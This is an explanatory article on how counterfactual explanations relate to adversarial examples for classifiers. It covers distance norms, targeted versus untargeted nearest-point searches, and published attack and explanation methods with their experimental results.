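# Desired output classes in counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

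## What are counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples?

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have changed a classifier's decision about it. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant what income would have led to approval. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually only slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Explainable AI researchers developed counterfactual explanations to help people affected by automated decisions, while security researchers study adversarial examples as a weakness that attackers can exploit. The same computation, a search near a given input for a point with a different output, can produce either one. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether that makes them the same thing.

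### Scores, regions and distances

A classifier takes an input x, written as a list of numbers, and returns one class from a fixed set. For a loan application, the numbers might be income, age and open debts; for a photograph, they are the brightness values of its pixels. Most modern classifiers compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph scores 4 for "banana", 3 for "notebook" and 1 for "toaster". The classifier outputs "banana". Other things being equal, a small change to the pixels is more likely to change the output to "notebook" than to "toaster", because the score for "notebook" is closer to the score for "banana".

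The inputs that a classifier labels "banana" make up that class's decision region. The regions together cover all possible inputs, including the vast majority of pixel combinations, which look like static. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two classes' scores tie. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates a boundary with an imaginary bank that considers only salary and number of pets, because its old records link pets with repayment. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 a year falls just on the rejection side. Either €1,000 more salary or two more pets would move the applicant across the boundary.

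Which of those two crossings is the shorter? That depends on how one measures distance, and the usual measures are four norms. Take the list of changes between the old input and the new one. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers changed, and ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Here are two ways to alter an image of four pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1:

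| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first altered image is nearer under ℓ0, the second is nearer under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the two are equally near under ℓ1. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, held the total ℓ1 change to an image fixed and capped how far any single colour value could move. In all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and ordinary (not specially hardened) model, a cap of 32 brightness steps out of 255 or tighter left the attack with at least 95% of its original success and reduced the largest single change by a median of 80%. An ℓ1 limit alone therefore does little to determine how the altered image looks. Closeness in any of these norms also doesn't guarantee that two images look alike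 to a person.

Distance is hard to define for tabular data because features have different units. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the paper that brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. For one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the plain ℓ2 search barely changed either and set race, which the data code as 0 or 1, to −1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4. Dividing each feature by its spread in the data gave a realistic grade-point average of 2.9, with an exam score of 34.1.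 They recommended ℓ1 with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that outliers barely affect), partly because ℓ1 tends to leave most features unchanged and a short list of changes is easier to explain.

### A refused loan and a printed sticker

In Wachter and colleagues' standard illustration, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns nothing about the inner workings of the classifier, which may have millions of parameters, and does not need to. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change before they apply again. Finding the smallest change matters mainly for the third purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines,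 2020) describes an applicant, Alice, who would get her mortgage with $10,000 more income. An extra $50,000 would also get her the mortgage, but telling her that would be much worse advice.

The sticker comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table and took another photo, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. Earlier attacks had mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. This one put no limit on how much the pixels in one visible patch could change, and left the rest of the scene alone. The change is therefore large in the ℓ∞ norm and fairly small in the ℓ0 norm.

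In both cases somebody wants a particular output. The applicant wants "approved", and the person with the sticker wants "toaster" rather than just any wrong label, such as "notebook".

### Six definitions

Freiesleben defines the terms for such cases in a single framework, which starts from a classifier f, an input x and a distance d between inputs. The distance need only be symmetric, non-negative, and zero exactly when the two inputs are identical.

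- An *alternative* to x is any input x′ that gets a different class: f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An *ε-alternative* is an alternative closer to x than some chosen limit ε, so d(x′, x) < ε. In attack research ε is the budget.
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An input is *misclassified* if the classifier's output differs from the input's true label, which usually means the label that competent people would give it.
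- An *adversarial* is an ε-alternative that is also misclassified.
- An alternative is *targeted* at a desired class if it receives that class.

The first five do not specify which new class the input must land in. They describe an ordinary counterfactual, which is the nearest alternative in any other class. Requiring a specific class can make the counterfactual farther from the input. For example, an applicant who wants premium-client terms may have to change more than one who only wants approval.

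If D(x) is the distance from x to its nearest alternative, then a budget of D(x) or less allows no ε-alternatives and therefore no adversarials. Counterfactuals involve no budget, so on Freiesleben's account one exists whenever the classifier gives any input a different class. Strictly, there may be no nearest point if the neighbouring region does not include its own boundary, but this cannot happen with digital inputs, which take finitely many values. Several counterfactuals may be equally close to x, giving equally good explanations of one decision that may not agree with each other.

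Freiesleben distinguishes these points from the forms in which they are presented. A counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual in a form a person can understand, such as the sentence about £45,000, and an adversarial example is a depiction of an adversarial, such as an image. Most authors are less strict and use "adversarial example" for the point itself.

The two definitions can overlap. Suppose the imaginary bank's applicant with one pet writes "three" on the form, and the bank approves the loan. This small change has flipped the output. If the refusal was correct, the approval is a mistake, because the applicant's ability to repay hasn't changed, and so the altered form is an adversarial example. If no smaller change would have got the loan approved, it is also a counterfactual.

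### One thing or two?

Most of the later argument refers back to a remark by Wachter and colleagues about DeepFool, an attack algorithm published in 2016 that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class. They called this "a counterfactual by a different name", but had two reservations. They thought attack researchers were using the wrong distances, which favour tiny changes to many variables over visible changes to a few. The altered images also seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they did not describe a possible world in the way that "if your income had been £45,000" does.

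Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the equivalence and reject both reservations. Against the first, they cite attacks that change a single pixel, which is as sparse as a change can be but explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that people have fooled a classifier with adversarial images that were printed and then photographed with poor cameras, so these images can occur in the world. They argue that the mathematics is identical in both cases and that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. People already reason about income and grade-point average, while the redness of one pixel has no such meaning for them. A counterfactual in familiar terms is informative even when it is damning. For example, if changing an applicant's race would have changed a hiring decision, that explains the decision and also gives a reason to throw it out.

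The formal half of this is well supported. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Wachter and colleagues' search with two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, on classifiers that are linear near the input. With suitable settings, all three methods move x perpendicularly towards the boundary and stop at the same point. For other settings, they prove limits on how far apart the results can lie, and the limit for the Carlini–Wagner attack tightens as x gets closer to the boundary.

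Freiesleben replies that counterfactuals and adversarial examples can solve the same optimisation problem and still be different kinds of thing. The argument uses a perfect classifier, which gives the true label to every input that has one. A search for the input nearest to a handwritten 3 that gets a different class might return a 9 that looks rather like the 3. This 9 is a proper counterfactual, and it shows where the classifier draws the line between the two digits. It is not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. A perfect classifier misclassifies no inputs, so it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, and the two therefore cannot be the same thing.

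The perfect-classifier argument is hard to fault logically, but it works only for someone who already agrees that an adversarial example must be misclassified. Whether an input counts as misclassified depends on which input's true label one checks. Freiesleben checks the label of the altered input, while attack research usually checks the label of the original. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, for example, count x′ as adversarial if its predicted class differs from the true label of the original input. By that formula, a 3 altered so much that it became a 9 would be an adversarial example against a perfect classifier, which is absurd. The formula does no harm in ordinary use because attackers keep their changes small, and a 3 that has changed imperceptibly is still a 3. So the perfect-classifier argument seems right about what people mean by an adversarial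 example, and it shows that the standard formula assumes the alteration was too slight to change the true label.

Misclassification also handles the cases that are difficult for Browne and Swift. The applicant who falsely claims to have two pets changes features that anyone can understand, but the result is still an attack. Freiesleben also cites methods that produce apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without first extracting human concepts from the network. Meaningful features therefore help an explanation, but they do not distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples.

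The same search often yields explanations for loan data but adversarial examples for images. Freiesleben attributes this to the training images, which cover only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, with examples of different classes far apart. The nearest point with another class is therefore very likely an input that was not in the training data, and the classifier's output is unreliable there. Against Wachter and colleagues, Freiesleben argues that these close inputs are often realistic, and that the dangerous adversarial examples are the realistic inputs missing from the training data. Loan data have fewer features with simpler dependencies, and people who search them usually choose distances and side conditions that keep the result realistic. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) still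 starts from the observation that standard gradient-based searches for image counterfactuals tend to produce adversarial examples.

Freiesleben admits that the definition's reliance on true labels is a drawback, because they are expensive to collect and sometimes do not exist. For example, a smear halfway between a 3 and a 9, with no agreed true label because experts disagree, can be an alternative and even a counterfactual, but never an adversarial example.

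Freiesleben's second difference, which the paper treats as the lesser one, is closeness. An attacker doesn't need the nearest misclassified point, since one slightly farther away works just as well and may fool other classifiers too. An explanation that uses a more distant point, however, can mislead. Suppose a bank rejects a woman, and the nearest alternative that would be accepted differs only in having a higher salary. If the bank instead shows her a slightly more distant alternative, with that higher salary and "male" in place of "female", the explanation makes her gender look like a cause even though it had no effect on the outcome.

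In practice, this second distinction is blurry. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), the algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations run a local search and stop at a nearby point with a different class, rather than finding the closest one. The paper calls such a point a "weak" counterfactual, as opposed to a "strong" one. Taken literally, Freiesleben's definition would exclude much of what is called a counterfactual explanation. Meanwhile, the minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues study do look for the closest misclassified point. Closeness therefore describes what an explanation should achieve, but it doesn't help much in sorting existing methods into explanations and attacks.

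Not everyone uses misclassification as the test. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), who use counterfactuals to train classifiers in *Counterfactual Training*, cite Freiesleben's criterion but deliberately choose another. They run a counterfactual search and treat its intermediate points as adversarial examples as long as every feature has changed by less than ε. A single search then supplies both kinds of training data. As a general definition, this would give odd results. If a bank rejects an applicant who is a few pounds short, and would be right to approve them with those few pounds, the version of the applicant with the extra money would be an adversarial example under this definition but only a counterfactual under Freiesleben's.

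## How does naming a desired class change the search for the nearest point?

A search for the nearest point combines a distance to minimise with a condition that the new input must meet. Naming a desired class changes only the condition. When any other class will do, the problem is

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

and when somebody has named a desired class t, it is

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t.

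The smallest distance is D(x) in the any-class problem and D_t(x) in the named-class problem. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write both as one problem with the condition f(x′) ∈ T, where T is the set of classes that count as success. For an untargeted attack, T contains every class except the original one. For a targeted attack it contains only t. (It can also contain a handful of acceptable classes.)

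Every alternative to x belongs to exactly one class other than f(x). The nearest alternative is therefore the nearest point of whichever other class comes closest:

D(x) = the smallest D_t(x) over all classes t ≠ f(x).

The distance from x to the nearest point in the desired class, D_t(x), can never be less than the distance to the nearest point in any other class than x's own, D(x), as long as both searches use the same distance measure and allow the same changes. If the classifier has only two classes, D_t(x) equals D(x) because there is only one other class to search. For example, if a bank's classifier outputs only "approved" or "refused", the nearest point for a refused applicant is the same whether or not the search names "approved". If the bank adds "premium client" as a third output, the two searches may find different points, because the nearest point that isn't "refused" could be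 "premium client".

### Three classes on a line

Suppose a classifier takes a single number u and computes scores of 0 for class A, u − 1 for class B and 2u − 4 for class C. For example, A could mean "refused", B "approved" and C "premium client", with u as extra income in some unit. The original input is u = 0. The last two columns of the table give margins, which are positive when a search has succeeded.

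| u | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Output | Best other score minus A's | C's score minus best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | A | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | A and B tie | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | B and C tie | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | C | 4 | 1 |

Class B begins at u = 1, so D(0) is 1. Class C's score equals A's at u = 2, but the classifier doesn't output C there because B's score is already higher than both. Class C begins at u = 3, where its score equals B's, so the distance to C is 3.

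The value 2 is misleading because it marks only the point where the desired class t overtakes the original class. t must also beat every other class, including ones that played no part in the original decision. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, write the any-class condition as the existence of some class y′ whose score exceeds the original class's. With K classes, this requires only one of K − 1 inequalities to hold, while a named class t must outscore all K − 1 other classes at the same input.

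### Crossing one boundary or clearing several

On a linear classifier, where each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the any-class search has an exact solution. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compute the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary between the original class o and each other class k:

|f_k(x) − f_o(x)| / ‖w_k − w_o‖₂

Here f_k is the score of class k and w_k is its list of weights. The numerator is the score gap, and the denominator is the most that gap can close per unit of movement. In the example, the weights for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, so the boundary between A and B is at distance |−1 − 0| / 1 = 1 and the one between A and C is at distance |−4 − 0| / 2 = 2. DeepFool moves x straight to the nearest boundary, which here is the one between A and B.

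This works because the original class's region is convex, with one flat wall for each class that can overtake it. The shortest way out is through the nearest wall. The boundary between B and C at u = 3 doesn't affect this route.

For class C, the same formula gives 2, which is wrong. C must beat A, which requires u ≥ 2, and also B, which requires u ≥ 3, so the farther boundary gives the right answer. With two features, taking the farther boundary can also fail. Suppose the scores are 2 − 2u for A, 1 − v for B and 0 for C, and the original input x is at u = 0, v = 0. C beats A once u reaches 1 and beats B once v reaches 1, so each boundary is at distance 1. Both conditions must hold, however, and the nearest point where they do is (1, 1), at distance √2 (about 1.41). Finding that point means projecting x onto a region enclosed by several boundaries, which under ℓ2 is a small quadratic optimisation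 problem. The nearest point in any other class is (0.4, −0.2), at distance 0.45 on the edge of B. Reaching it lowers v, whereas C requires a higher v.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so DeepFool approximates every score by a linear function at the current point, steps to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and repeats until the class changes. It then overshoots by 2% to move the point across the boundary. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but it did well in practice. On one small network for handwritten digits, its changes averaged 20% of the image's norm and took 110 milliseconds per image to compute. An earlier method that solved a series of optimisation problems averaged 25% and took over four seconds per image.

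DeepFool chooses the class itself at every step, so an attacker cannot name one. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a software library of attacks, accordingly lists DeepFool as unavailable for targeted attacks. A modified version could move to the boundary with C, check which class now scores highest, move to the boundary between that class and C, and so on. This reaches the nearest point of C in both examples above, but in general such successive projections find a point of the region that is not necessarily the nearest.

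### Penalties in place of conditions

A classifier's predicted class changes abruptly, so the condition f(x′) = t gives a gradient-based search no slope to follow. The usual remedy is to replace the condition with a smooth penalty and minimise a weighted sum of distance and penalty. Zhang and colleagues trace this approach to Szegedy and colleagues' early work on adversarial examples, which used cross-entropy as the penalty. Cross-entropy is high when the classifier gives the desired class t a low probability.

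When a desired class t is named, the search minimises the cross-entropy for t, which raises t's probability. When no class is named, it maximises the cross-entropy for the original class, which lowers that class's probability but does not specify which class gains.

Wachter and colleagues' search for counterfactual explanations uses a different penalty. In the notation of Pawelczyk and colleagues, it minimises

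(f(x′) − s)² + λ·d(x, x′),

where f is now a single score, s is the score to reach, and λ sets the price of distance. For a two-class model, s = 0 is the score at which approval has a probability of 50%. A large λ keeps x′ close to x and well short of s, while a small λ lets it travel. Take the score u − 1 with x at u = 0, s = 0 and squared distance. The minimum then falls at u = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 0.99 for λ = 0.01. No positive λ gets all the way to the boundary at 1, so one lowers λ until the result is close enough. (Pawelczyk and colleagues describe λ as increasing during the search. That would suit a formula with λ on the score term, but with λ on the distance it has to shrink.)

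Naming a class here means choosing which score to track and what value of s to reach. This is easy with two classes. With more, one might track the probability of t and set s to 50%, which guarantees that t wins but may push the search farther than necessary. Suppose the three-class example turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. At u = 3, B and C have about 47% each and A has 6%, and C wins beyond that point. A search for 50% would continue to about u = 3.11. With 1,000 classes, the winner's probability can be far below 50%, and the extra distance can be larger.

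Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017 gets round this by penalising a margin instead of a gap to a fixed score. It minimises distance plus Λ·F(x′), where F is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs t. The form of F that they recommend is

max(0, highest score of any other class − score of t).

This is how far t's score falls below the highest score, and it is zero once t has the highest score. The any-class counterpart is max(0, score of the original class − highest score of any other class). Both appear in the three-class table with the signs reversed and the successes set to zero. At u = 0, the penalty for class C is 4 and the any-class penalty is 1. At u = 2, the penalty for C is 1 and the any-class penalty is zero.

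The weight Λ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the distance, and naming a class raises the weight needed. With squared distance in the example, the any-class search reaches its boundary at u = 1 once Λ is 2, while the search for C reaches u = 3 only once Λ is 6. For any Λ between 1 and 2, the search for C stops at u = 1, on the edge of B. Beyond that point B's score rises along with C's, so the penalty falls only half as fast. Gambella and colleagues note that a binary search can find a value of Λ at which the condition holds.

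### When explanation and attack methods find the same point

These formulas also give the settings at which, as Pawelczyk and colleagues proved, Wachter and colleagues' search and the two attacks stop at the same point. The proof covers two classes and a score that is linear near x, with weights w. Lemma 1 of their paper simplifies so that each method's change to x is a multiple of w:

| Method | Change to x |
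|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w |
| DeepFool | −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | c · w, where c is the weight on its penalty |

With s = 0, the counterfactual explanation approaches DeepFool's point as λ shrinks to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the same point if c = −f(x)/‖w‖². Pawelczyk and colleagues say the methods agree exactly at a particular positive λ, but by their own formula they agree only in the limit. This error doesn't affect the main point.

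They also compare an explanation method called C-CHVAE with an attack called NAE. To keep their results realistic, both search the codes of a generative model, which turns each code into an input. If the two use the same generative model and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, they solve the same problem. Their results can still differ, because each samples at random until it succeeds. The distance between the results is at most L·(r₁ + r₂), where L limits how fast the generated input can change with the code, and r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the two searches succeeded.

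Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regressions and neural networks on census records of 48,842 people labelled by income above or below $50,000, records of 10,000 defendants with bail decisions, and 1,000 German credit applications. They then moved cases from the unfavourable class to the favourable one, and all the results stayed within the bounds. They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them and correlated the rankings. On the neural network for the census data, Wachter and colleagues' search had an average correlation of 0.92 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.93 with DeepFool, but only 0.74 with NAE. C-CHVAE had an average correlation of 0.98 with NAE, but only 0.70 and 0.63 with the other two attacks. The similarity of the rankings depended less on whether the methods were built to explain or to attack than on whether they confined their search to realistic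 inputs.

This is good evidence, but only for two classes, where naming the desired class makes no difference. The result doesn't carry over to three classes. On the A, B, C classifier, DeepFool stops at u = 1 whatever its settings, while a search for C in the style of Wachter and colleagues moves toward u = 3. The experiments also treated every feature as changeable so that the methods could be compared on equal terms, whereas loan explanations usually rule out some changes.

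### When the classifier returns only its decision

The penalties above need scores, and often gradients. A deployed system may return nothing except a class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, set up this case with a success function S computed from the classifier's probabilities F:

- untargeted: S(x′) = the highest F of any other class − F of the original class
- targeted: S(x′) = F of t − the highest F of any other class

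An attack succeeds exactly when S(x′) is positive, as with the margins in the last two columns of the table. An attacker who receives only decisions can tell whether S is positive but not how large it is. When searching for class C from u = 0, the attacker gets the answer "not C" at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.9, and so can't tell that 2.9 is close to class C. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting from a point that already succeeds and moving towards the original input, staying on the successful side of the boundary.

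An any-class attack can easily find a starting point. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, fill an image with random pixel values and redraw them if the classifier still returns the original class. Chen and colleagues mix more and more noise into the original image until its class changes. For a targeted attack, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, observe that random noise almost never produces one specific class. All three groups therefore begin a targeted search with an image that the classifier already assigns to the desired class t, usually an ordinary photograph of something in that class. This image is not yet an adversarial example, because the classifier has labelled it correctly. It becomes one only if the search can bring it close enough to the original image.

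HopSkipJump closes the distance in rounds of three steps:

1. It halves the interval between the current successful point and the original input again and again, to find a point next to the boundary.
2. It sends the classifier many slightly altered copies of that point, scores each +1 or −1 for success or failure, and averages the alterations with those signs. The average points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the successful region.
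3. It steps that way, halving the step until the result is still a success, and the next round begins.

Starting from a photograph of something else makes the search slower and less reliable. Liu and colleagues' any-class attack assumes the boundary is nearly flat around the starting point, so that a direction estimated there also works from the original image. That assumption fails between two unrelated photographs, so their targeted attack has to move gradually along the boundary, re-estimating the direction as it goes. Chen and colleagues warn that a search from an arbitrary image of the desired class can get trapped in a poor local minimum. On 32 × 32 colour photographs, Chen and colleagues' any-class attack needed 1,000 queries to bring 70–90% of images within an average change of 4 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, and the targeted version needed 2,000 to 5,000. Some of the extra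 distance in such results therefore comes from the search, and D_t(x) itself may be smaller.

### Aiming at one class after another when any error counts

A robustness test measures how often a classifier stays correct when an attacker may change each input by up to a budget ε. Any wrong class counts as a failure, so the relevant quantity is D(x), and the test does not in theory require naming a class. Testers often name one anyway because an attack can miss an error, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Targeting the wrong classes one at a time can reduce the number of missed errors.

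Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate the problem using a linear classifier with one feature and three classes. The original class is 0. Moving right brings class 1's score closer to class 0's, but it never catches up within the budget. Class 2's score does catch up when moving left. The standard any-class attack, projected gradient descent, picks a random starting point within the budget and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the margin (the highest other score minus class 0's score). If it starts on the right, it moves further right, reaches the limit of the budget and finds no error. If it starts on the left, it succeeds. At least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. In a harder version of the example, where class 2 leads only in a small part of the range, two starts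 succeed 25% of the time.

Their remedy, MultiTargeted, gives each run its own class t and raises only the score of t minus the score of the original class. In the example, one run goes right and fails, but the other goes left and succeeds, so the attack always finds the error. On a linear classifier, the highest-other-score margin is the maximum of several straight lines, so a climb can end on the wrong peak. Each separate difference is a single straight line, which has no false peaks. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear classifier if the set of allowed changes is convex and each wrong class gets at least one run.

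MultiTargeted does not solve the targeted problem, because its objective compares t only with the original class. A run aimed at C from u = 0 would raise C's score minus A's, and the attack would record a success on passing u = 1, where the classifier switches to B. That result is fine for a robustness test but useless to an attacker who needs C.

To see how often the trap occurs, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Among the inputs with an error in reach, the standard attack with two starts found the error 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted found it every time. The standard attack missed only when a single wrong class was in reach, and in those cases it succeeded 92.39% of the time. It is therefore weakest on good classifiers, which leave few wrong classes in reach and for which a reliable test matters most.

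For deep networks the proof no longer holds, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases where the standard attack does better. Their results on real networks are mixed. MultiTargeted cut the accuracy of a well-known defended model for small colour photographs to 44.03% at a budget of 8/255, which put it first on that model's public leaderboard. On the matching model for handwritten digits, it cut accuracy to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned standard attack cut it to 88.21%.

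Targeting several wrong classes in turn soon became routine. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, became the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard. In its standard version, two of its four attacks aim at up to nine wrong classes, one after another.

More recent work measures whether those runs are worth their cost. Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of minimum-norm attacks and gave each one three kinds of run where it supported them: a plain untargeted run, restarts from five random points, and runs aimed at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. In the targeted runs any misclassification still counted, and "targeting serves only to guide the trajectory". A greedy procedure then handed out a fixed number of queries, always to the run that brought the largest improvement per extra query on 17 defended models. Improvement here meant getting closer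 to the best result of the whole pool, over all budgets ε at once. Adding up the queries that went to targeted runs gives this picture:

| Norm | Of 4,000 queries | Of 8,000 queries | Of 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0 | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 0 | 2,200 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With few queries, plain runs and restarts are always the better choice. With more, targeted runs take up about 40% of the queries under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and almost none under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ result is surprising because Gowal and colleagues made their case in that norm. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are close to their ceiling even with few queries, probably because researchers have studied that norm so much. The attacks selected for ℓ1 included no targeted runs, yet they did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models that the procedure had not used. A greedy procedure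 can miss runs that help only in combination, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that targeting a class is useless, but it does suggest that random restarts often do the same job.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) describes a different failure, class drift, in attacks that can read the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. Two of these attacks, SimBA and a version of Square Attack, try random changes and keep those that lower the probability of the true class. This objective doesn't favour any particular wrong class, so the probability taken from the true class spreads over many others, and the image moves from the neighbourhood of one class to that of the next. Tariolle and Yger's fix is to run the attack untargeted for a few steps, then target the most probable wrong class from then on.

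The experiments tested three attacks on five standard image classifiers with 1,000 classes, using 100 images each, a perturbation limit of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and at most 10,000 steps. For comparison, an "oracle" run targeted from the start the class that the untargeted attack had ended up in. On ResNet-50, the hardest of the five for SimBA, switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack during the run raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70%, level with the oracle. Square Attack's rate rose from 81% to 94%, against 95% for the oracle. The timing of the switch hardly mattered, with no detectable difference between 5 and 500 steps. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, didn't benefit, and on one network its success rate fell from 49% to 41%.

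Success depended heavily on the target class. Aiming at a random wrong class cut SimBA's success rate to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%, far below the untargeted rates. That fits the inequality between D_t(x) and D(x), since a random class will often lie beyond the budget even when another class is well within it. Aiming from the outset at the runner-up on the unaltered image did almost as well as waiting to choose a target, with SimBA succeeding 79% of the time against 80% in that comparison.

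Tariolle and Yger interpret their method as a stand-in for the margin loss, which compares the true class with its strongest rival at every step and so always gives the search a direction. A test on Square Attack with up to 15,000 steps supports this interpretation. With the margin loss, the untargeted attack succeeded on 98.7% of images, and fixing a target class did not improve the success rate. With cross-entropy, the untargeted attack succeeded on 85.0%, and fixing a target class raised that to 98.0%.

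This is compatible with Gowal and colleagues' finding that the margin loss was the problem, because the two papers describe different mistakes. When the loss mentions only the true class, a search can fail to follow any one rival class for long, and settling on one early fixes this. A search with the margin loss does follow a rival, but it may be one that cannot overtake the true class within the budget. Settling early would not help there. In Gowal and colleagues' example, a search that started on the wrong side would lock on to class 1 and fail, and it would find the error only by trying the other class as well. Square Attack's 98.7% also left little room for any improvement to show.

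Neither oracle nor opportunistic targeting helps much when no error is within the attack's reach. Tariolle and Yger repeated their test with 50 images on two networks trained on adversarial examples, and found no significant difference between untargeted, oracle and opportunistic runs. On the ResNet-50 network, the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 steps or had still not succeeded by the end of the run, and it failed on almost the same images in all three kinds of run.

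## When is the nearest point of the desired class not an ordinary counterfactual?

In the journal version of the paper, Freiesleben describes a poor applicant whom a bank has rejected and who wants the classifier to output "premium client", which brings better conditions than a standard approval. The nearest input with that output is a targeted counterfactual, but it may not be an ordinary one, because a smaller change may move the applicant from "rejected" to another class, such as approval on standard terms.

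A targeted counterfactual always has a different class from the original input x, so it is always an alternative to x. It is an ordinary counterfactual exactly when no other alternative is nearer:

D_t(x) = D(x).

D_t(x) cannot be smaller than D(x). If it is larger, some point outside class t is nearer to x than every point in t, so no targeted counterfactual is an ordinary one. If the two distances are equal, every targeted counterfactual is an ordinary one because it lies at distance D(x), even if another class is equally near.

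Freiesleben gives no figures, so consider a bank that looks only at income and debt, both in units of €10,000, and subtracts debt from income to get a score. It rejects applicants who score below 2, offers standard terms from 2 to just below 5, and offers premium terms from 5 upwards. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 scores 1. Under ℓ2, the nearest approval is at (3.5, 1.5), which means €35,000 of income and €15,000 of debt, at a distance of 0.71. The nearest premium point is (5, 0), with €50,000 of income and no debt, at a distance of 2.83. The other distance measures give different figures:

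| Measure | Distance to standard terms | Distance to premium terms | Is the premium point an ordinary counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 4 | No |
| ℓ2 | 0.71 | 2.83 | No |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, by a tie |

### Classes along a single scale

The first three rows agree because the bank's classes lie in order along one continuous score. On the straight line from a rejected applicant x to any premium point p, the score goes continuously from below 2 to 5 or more, so it passes through the standard range at some point q. If q lies a fraction λ of the way along the line, its distance from x is λ times the distance from x to p, because scaling a change by λ scales its norm by λ. Since λ is less than 1, q is nearer to x than p is. This includes the case where p is the nearest premium point, so the standard class is always strictly nearer to a rejected applicant than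 the premium class.

For a client already in the middle class, whether the nearest premium point is an ordinary counterfactual depends on the score. A standard client with a score of 4 is 0.71 from premium terms under ℓ2 and at least 1.41 from rejection, so the nearest premium point is an ordinary counterfactual. With a score of 3 the distances swap, and the ordinary counterfactual is a rejection. It shows how small a change would have lost the client the loan, which doesn't help a client who wants better terms.

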